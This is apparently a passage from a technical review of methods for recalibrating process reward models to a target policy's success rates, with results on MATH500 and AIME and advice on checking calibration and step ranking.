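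Park and colleagues prove a lower bound on this approach's chance of success. At C = 0.99, if the true success probability is above the predicted quantile 90% of the time, the bound is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. The proof assumes unlimited samples, a verifier that always picks a correct solution when there is one, and test problems of the same kind as the calibration problems.

Chance error in eight rollouts also lowers the 10% quantile, making it more cautious than the target's true success probability requires. If every prefix in a group has q = 0.5, the 10% quantile of the observed rates is 2 successes in 8, or 0.25, so the system draws 11 samples when 5 would be enough. If q is below 0.25, more than a tenth of prefixes get no successes, so the quantile is zero and the system samples as many solutions as its limit allows. More rollouts per prefix would reduce this oversampling.

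### How well recalibration works

Recalibration lowered the Brier score on MATH500 by 18% to 71% for all six target policies. The largest drop was for the 1B Llama model, from 0.241 to 0.069. On AIME, every policy's Brier score fell by at least 75%, although the calibration questions all came from MATH.

The AIME result is less impressive than it looks. Almost all of the 1B Llama model's attempts fail there, so giving every prefix a score of zero would do about as well as the 0.003 reached after recalibration. When each range of scores gets equal weight, the errors are still large after recalibration. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the error falls only from 0.46 to 0.40. The few AIME prefixes that still get high scores are probably scored much too high.

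Park and colleagues also tried simpler corrections that adjust each score using only its value. *Temperature scaling* makes all scores more or less extreme, *isotonic regression* maps scores to new ones with a fitted curve that never falls, and *histogram binning* replaces each score with the average success rate of similar scores. These corrections helped with weak models whose scores were consistently too high, but did poorly on AIME. The new output layer can also use the prefix, so it can lower the score of an Olympiad-style problem more than that of a school problem that started with the same score.

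To measure the savings, they used the 10% quantile to set the number of solutions per problem, with C = 0.99 and a limit of 64, and then ranked the solutions by the original scores. These are the MATH500 results:

| Target policy | Accuracy, always 64 solutions | Accuracy, adaptive number | Share of the 64 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 62.2% | 36% |
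| R1-Llama-8B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 76.6% | 75.4% | 25% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 85.7% | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.4% | 83.7% | 23% |

The adaptive method saved 36% to 77% of the samples and lost 0.7 to 2.2 points. A smaller fixed budget of 16 or 32 samples would also save compute, so a team should compare the two before adopting the adaptive method. On AIME, the adaptive method used 91% to 100% of the samples because it gives the most samples to the problems the target is least likely to solve. Park and colleagues suggest that a system could instead decline such problems or pass them to a stronger model.

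The same formula can limit how many prefixes beam search keeps or how many next steps it samples from each. On MATH500, both versions stayed within about two points of the full search or beat it. R1-Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.4% with 40% of the usual sampling. The smaller search may have done better because a wider one gives the PRM more chances to choose a bad step that it overrates.

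### Predicting the whole distribution

Quantile regression only gives estimates for the levels chosen before training, and because it fits each level separately, its 50% estimate can come out below its 10% estimate. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) avoid both problems with *conditional optimal transport*.

Optimal transport turns one distribution into another while moving probability mass as little as possible. For numbers on a line, this means keeping them in order, matching the lowest value to the lowest and so on upwards. The method learns such a map from the PRM's internal representation of each prefix. The network's design keeps the predicted success probability from falling as the quantile level rises, so a user can choose any level after training.

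The system can then use the whole distribution to choose the number of samples, taking the smallest N for which the chance of at least one correct solution, averaged over the predicted values of q, reaches C. For the problems split evenly between q = 0.2 and q = 0.8, this gives 11 samples at C = 0.95, compared with 5 from the average and 14 from the low quantile. With 11 samples, the chance of at least one correct solution is above 95% overall but only 91% for the harder problems.

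With the same Qwen PRM and six target policies, optimal transport reduced the Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH500 and 66% on AIME, compared with 25% and 47% for quantile regression. The comparison favours optimal transport in two ways. Ma and colleagues used the mean of the predictions for optimal transport but the median for quantile regression, and the mean minimises squared error. They also trained only a single output layer for quantile regression, without the added weights inside the PRM. The MATH500 figures include questions used for training, so the AIME figures are better evidence of how the methods perform on new problems.

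Neither method was reliable with every PRM. With the Math-Shepherd PRM, optimal transport worsened the six policies' Brier scores on AIME by an average of 52%, and quantile regression worsened them by 62%. For R1-Qwen-7B, optimal transport raised the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.47, almost entirely because the adjusted scores were too high. Ma and colleagues explain that calibration can't recover information that the PRM's ranking lacks. The change from MATH to AIME problems probably contributed too. R1-Qwen-7B solves most MATH problems, so a correction fitted on them may raise scores that should stay low on AIME.

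### Lowering scores without new rollouts

Qiao and colleagues train a new PRM but need no rollouts from the target policy. Their BayesianPRM has 20 output heads that score each prefix separately. A fixed random network attached to each head keeps the heads from all learning the same function. A second network learns from held-out success counts which heads are reliable for which prefixes.

A final conservative step shifts weight towards the heads with lower scores. If head m has trust weight w and score r, its new weight is proportional to

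w · exp(−r/0.05),

and the final score is the weighted average. Two equally trusted heads with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 give a final score of 0.704, close to the lower one. If both heads give 0.9, the final score stays at 0.9.

The size of the correction therefore depends on how much the heads' scores differ, not on the target policy. All the heads learn from the same completer's labels, so if that completer reliably succeeds from a certain kind of prefix, they will all give it a high score, even if the target policy usually fails there. More training data would tend to bring the heads' scores closer together and shrink the correction, without changing the difference between the completer and the target policy.

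The conservative step can only lower scores. That is the right direction when the target is weaker than the completer, but when the target is stronger, the scores are already too low and lowering them further makes them less accurate. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the correction works in only one direction and that its strength must be set by hand.

In their results, overall error fell but underestimation increased. For InternVL3-8B, the average Brier score fell from 0.209 with an ordinary PRM to 0.173. The part due to overestimation fell from 0.195 to 0.148, while the part due to underestimation rose from 0.015 to 0.026. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average score fell from 0.249 to 0.221, but the underestimation part roughly doubled, from 0.027 to 0.056.

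Qiao and colleagues also tested a version with success counts from the target itself. InternVL3-8B wrote 16 rollouts from each prefix in a fifth of the training data, and the researchers used these counts to train the network that weights the heads. They recalibrated an ordinary PRM on the same counts with Park and colleagues' quantile regression:

| Method | Rollouts from the target | Brier score | Best-of-16 accuracy |
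|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | No | 0.209 | 55.0% |
| BayesianPRM | No | 0.173 | 56.5% |
| Quantile regression | Yes | 0.167 | 56.0% |
| BayesianPRM | Yes | 0.123 | 56.8% |

The target's own rollouts cut BayesianPRM's Brier score by 29% but improved its choice of solutions by only about a quarter of a point, well within the variation between training runs. A team that only ranks finished solutions would gain little from collecting these rollouts. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning had Brier scores between 0.24 and 0.28, worse than the uncorrected ordinary PRM. That PRM had more training data, but the result still suggests that a simple correction may not carry over to new benchmarks.

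### Relabelling and retraining

Changing the level of the scores isn't enough if different things are difficult for the target, as in the earlier example of two routes through a counting problem. Park and colleagues' method can in principle reverse the order of two scores, because it uses the prefix. But they ranked with the original scores, so they didn't test whether it does.

The direct solution is to make new labels with the target policy as the completer. Keeping the old prefixes and replacing only the rollouts takes less compute and still removes the policy difference from the labels. If the target writes in a different style or makes different mistakes, it should write new solutions as well, so that the PRM also learns from the kind of prefix it will score. Snell and colleagues did this for their PaLM 2 model.

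The compute needed for retraining depends mostly on the length of the solutions. It ranged from under 400 GPU-hours for Ding and colleagues' short solutions to about 23,000 for Yang and colleagues' long ones. Retraining is therefore practical for a target policy that writes short solutions and will stay in use for a while.

Using fixed step labels is harder to justify while the policy is still training, because each update makes them a little more out of date. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) addresses this by alternating between training the process reward model (PRM) and training the policy. In the version that learns from expert demonstrations, each round first updates the PRM and then trains the policy to maximise the new scores. The PRM then never lags by more than one round, but updating it every round takes extra compute.

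### Live rollouts during training

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces the learned score with rollouts from the current policy. Standard PPO trains a second model, the *value network*, to predict the policy's success probability from each prefix, and credits each step with the change in that prediction. VinePPO instead samples 9 rollouts from each prefix and uses the fraction that succeed as the estimate. A ten-step solution needs 90 extra rollouts, which are used only to estimate values.

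VinePPO always generates its rollouts with the current policy, so there is no policy difference to correct. Sampling error remains, but it doesn't bias the estimates. Setlur and colleagues found that rewarding changes in the policy's own success probability gives the same update as rewarding final answers. VinePPO is consistent with this finding because its average update is also the same. Its advantage is that better value estimates make individual updates less noisy.

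The extra sampling made each round of training up to twice as long for a 7B model and up to five times as long for a 1.1B model. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about two thirds of the time for the 7B model and a third of the time for the 1.1B model. Accuracy improved as the number of rollouts rose from 1 to 3 to 9.

To find out why PPO did worse, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the 7B model's true success probabilities from 256 rollouts per prefix. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of those values 70% to 90% of the time, while the value network's accuracy started much lower and rose to 65%. Nine rollouts can't come that close that often when the success probability is near 0.5. At q = 0.5, the nearest possible fractions are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by 0.056. Most prefixes must therefore have had a success probability near 0 or 1, where a few rollouts are enough.

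The value network also ranked steps poorly. Given five possible next steps from the same prefix, it ranked the best one first hardly more often than chance for most of training. It was trained alongside the policy throughout, so keeping a learned score up to date doesn't guarantee that it distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

Live rollouts are practical in training because the answers are known, so a team can count how many rollouts succeed. A team that wants to guide search on new problems at deployment doesn't have those answers and still needs a PRM.

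### One model for many policies

Another approach is to give the scoring model a description of the policy. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy by a list of questions, each marked with whether the policy answered it correctly. The model takes this list and a new question as input and predicts the policy's chance of answering the new question correctly. When the policy changes, the user updates the list without changing the model's weights.

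An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, which a trained adapter reduces to a small set of features. TabPFN, a model for making predictions from tables, then compares the new question with those in the policy's record.

Training such a model on many policies at once creates a shortcut. It can reduce its loss by learning only that some policies are stronger than others, while ignoring the question. To prevent this, the researchers add a loss that compares two questions from the same policy's record, one answered correctly (i) and one not (j):

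−log σ(s_i − s_j),

where s is the model's raw output and σ the sigmoid function. Raising both outputs by the same amount leaves this loss unchanged, so the model can lower it only by telling the questions apart. A second loss, the usual cross-entropy, keeps the predicted probabilities at the right level.

They tested V0 on three language models during reinforcement learning. The measure of ranking, AUC, is the chance that a question the policy answers correctly gets a higher prediction than one it answers wrongly, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

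| Policy | AUC in first epoch, V0 | AUC in first epoch, value network | Squared error, V0 | Squared error, value network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 0.887 | 0.708 | 0.072 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.893 | 0.731 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.883 | 0.637 | 0.099 | 0.140 |

V0's lead was largest early on, before the value network had learned much about the policy. Over all epochs, the value network's AUC rose to between 0.83 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for V0. For Qwen3-4B, V0 ranked questions better than the value network but was no better calibrated.

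V0 predicts success only from the bare problem. It could set the number of solutions for best-of-N or send each question to the cheapest suitable model, but it can't score steps or guide beam search. A version for steps would probably need a record of prefixes with their success rates, the same kind of data that recalibration uses. *V0.5* (2026) also works from the bare problem, but it combines V0's prediction with a few fresh rollouts during reinforcement learning, so the policy's latest attempts can correct an outdated prediction.

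### Checking the adjusted scores

Whichever method a team chooses, it can check the adjusted scores with fresh rollouts on problems not used in the adjustment. A workable test uses 100 problems. For each problem, the target policy writes part of a solution, then four alternative next steps, and runs 16 rollouts from each step. The total is 6,400 rollouts, about 2% of the number used for Park and colleagues' calibration set. The sampling settings should match those in deployment.

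Calibration and ranking need to be measured separately. A PRM that gives every prefix the target policy's average success rate is perfectly calibrated on average but can't rank the prefixes. If a PRM instead outputs the square of the true success probability, it ranks prefixes perfectly, but its scores are too low.

To check calibration, the team can group the prefixes by score and compare each group's average score with its average success rate. The Brier score is a useful single figure, but part of it is chance error in the rollouts. Subtracting the average of p(1 − p)/(N − 1) over the prefixes removes that part, where p is a prefix's observed success rate in N rollouts. For a prefix with 8 successes in 16 rollouts, the correction is 0.017.

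The team should test ranking only among alternative next steps from the same prefix, because a PRM can do well across problems just by telling easy ones from hard ones. In VinePPO's comparison, PPO's value network explained 70% to 90% of the variation in outcomes by a standard overall measure, but it was close to chance at choosing among next steps. With 16 rollouts per step, differences of one or two successes are mostly chance, so the team should count only pairs that differ by at least six successes and report how often the better step gets the higher score.

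A team that works on both school and Olympiad problems should report results on the two separately, since the Math-Shepherd PRM's calibration on AIME got much worse after an adjustment fitted on MATH. If the scores are poorly calibrated but still rank steps well, recalibration is probably enough. If the PRM often scores the worse step higher, the team should relabel the steps with the target policy before using the scores to guide search.
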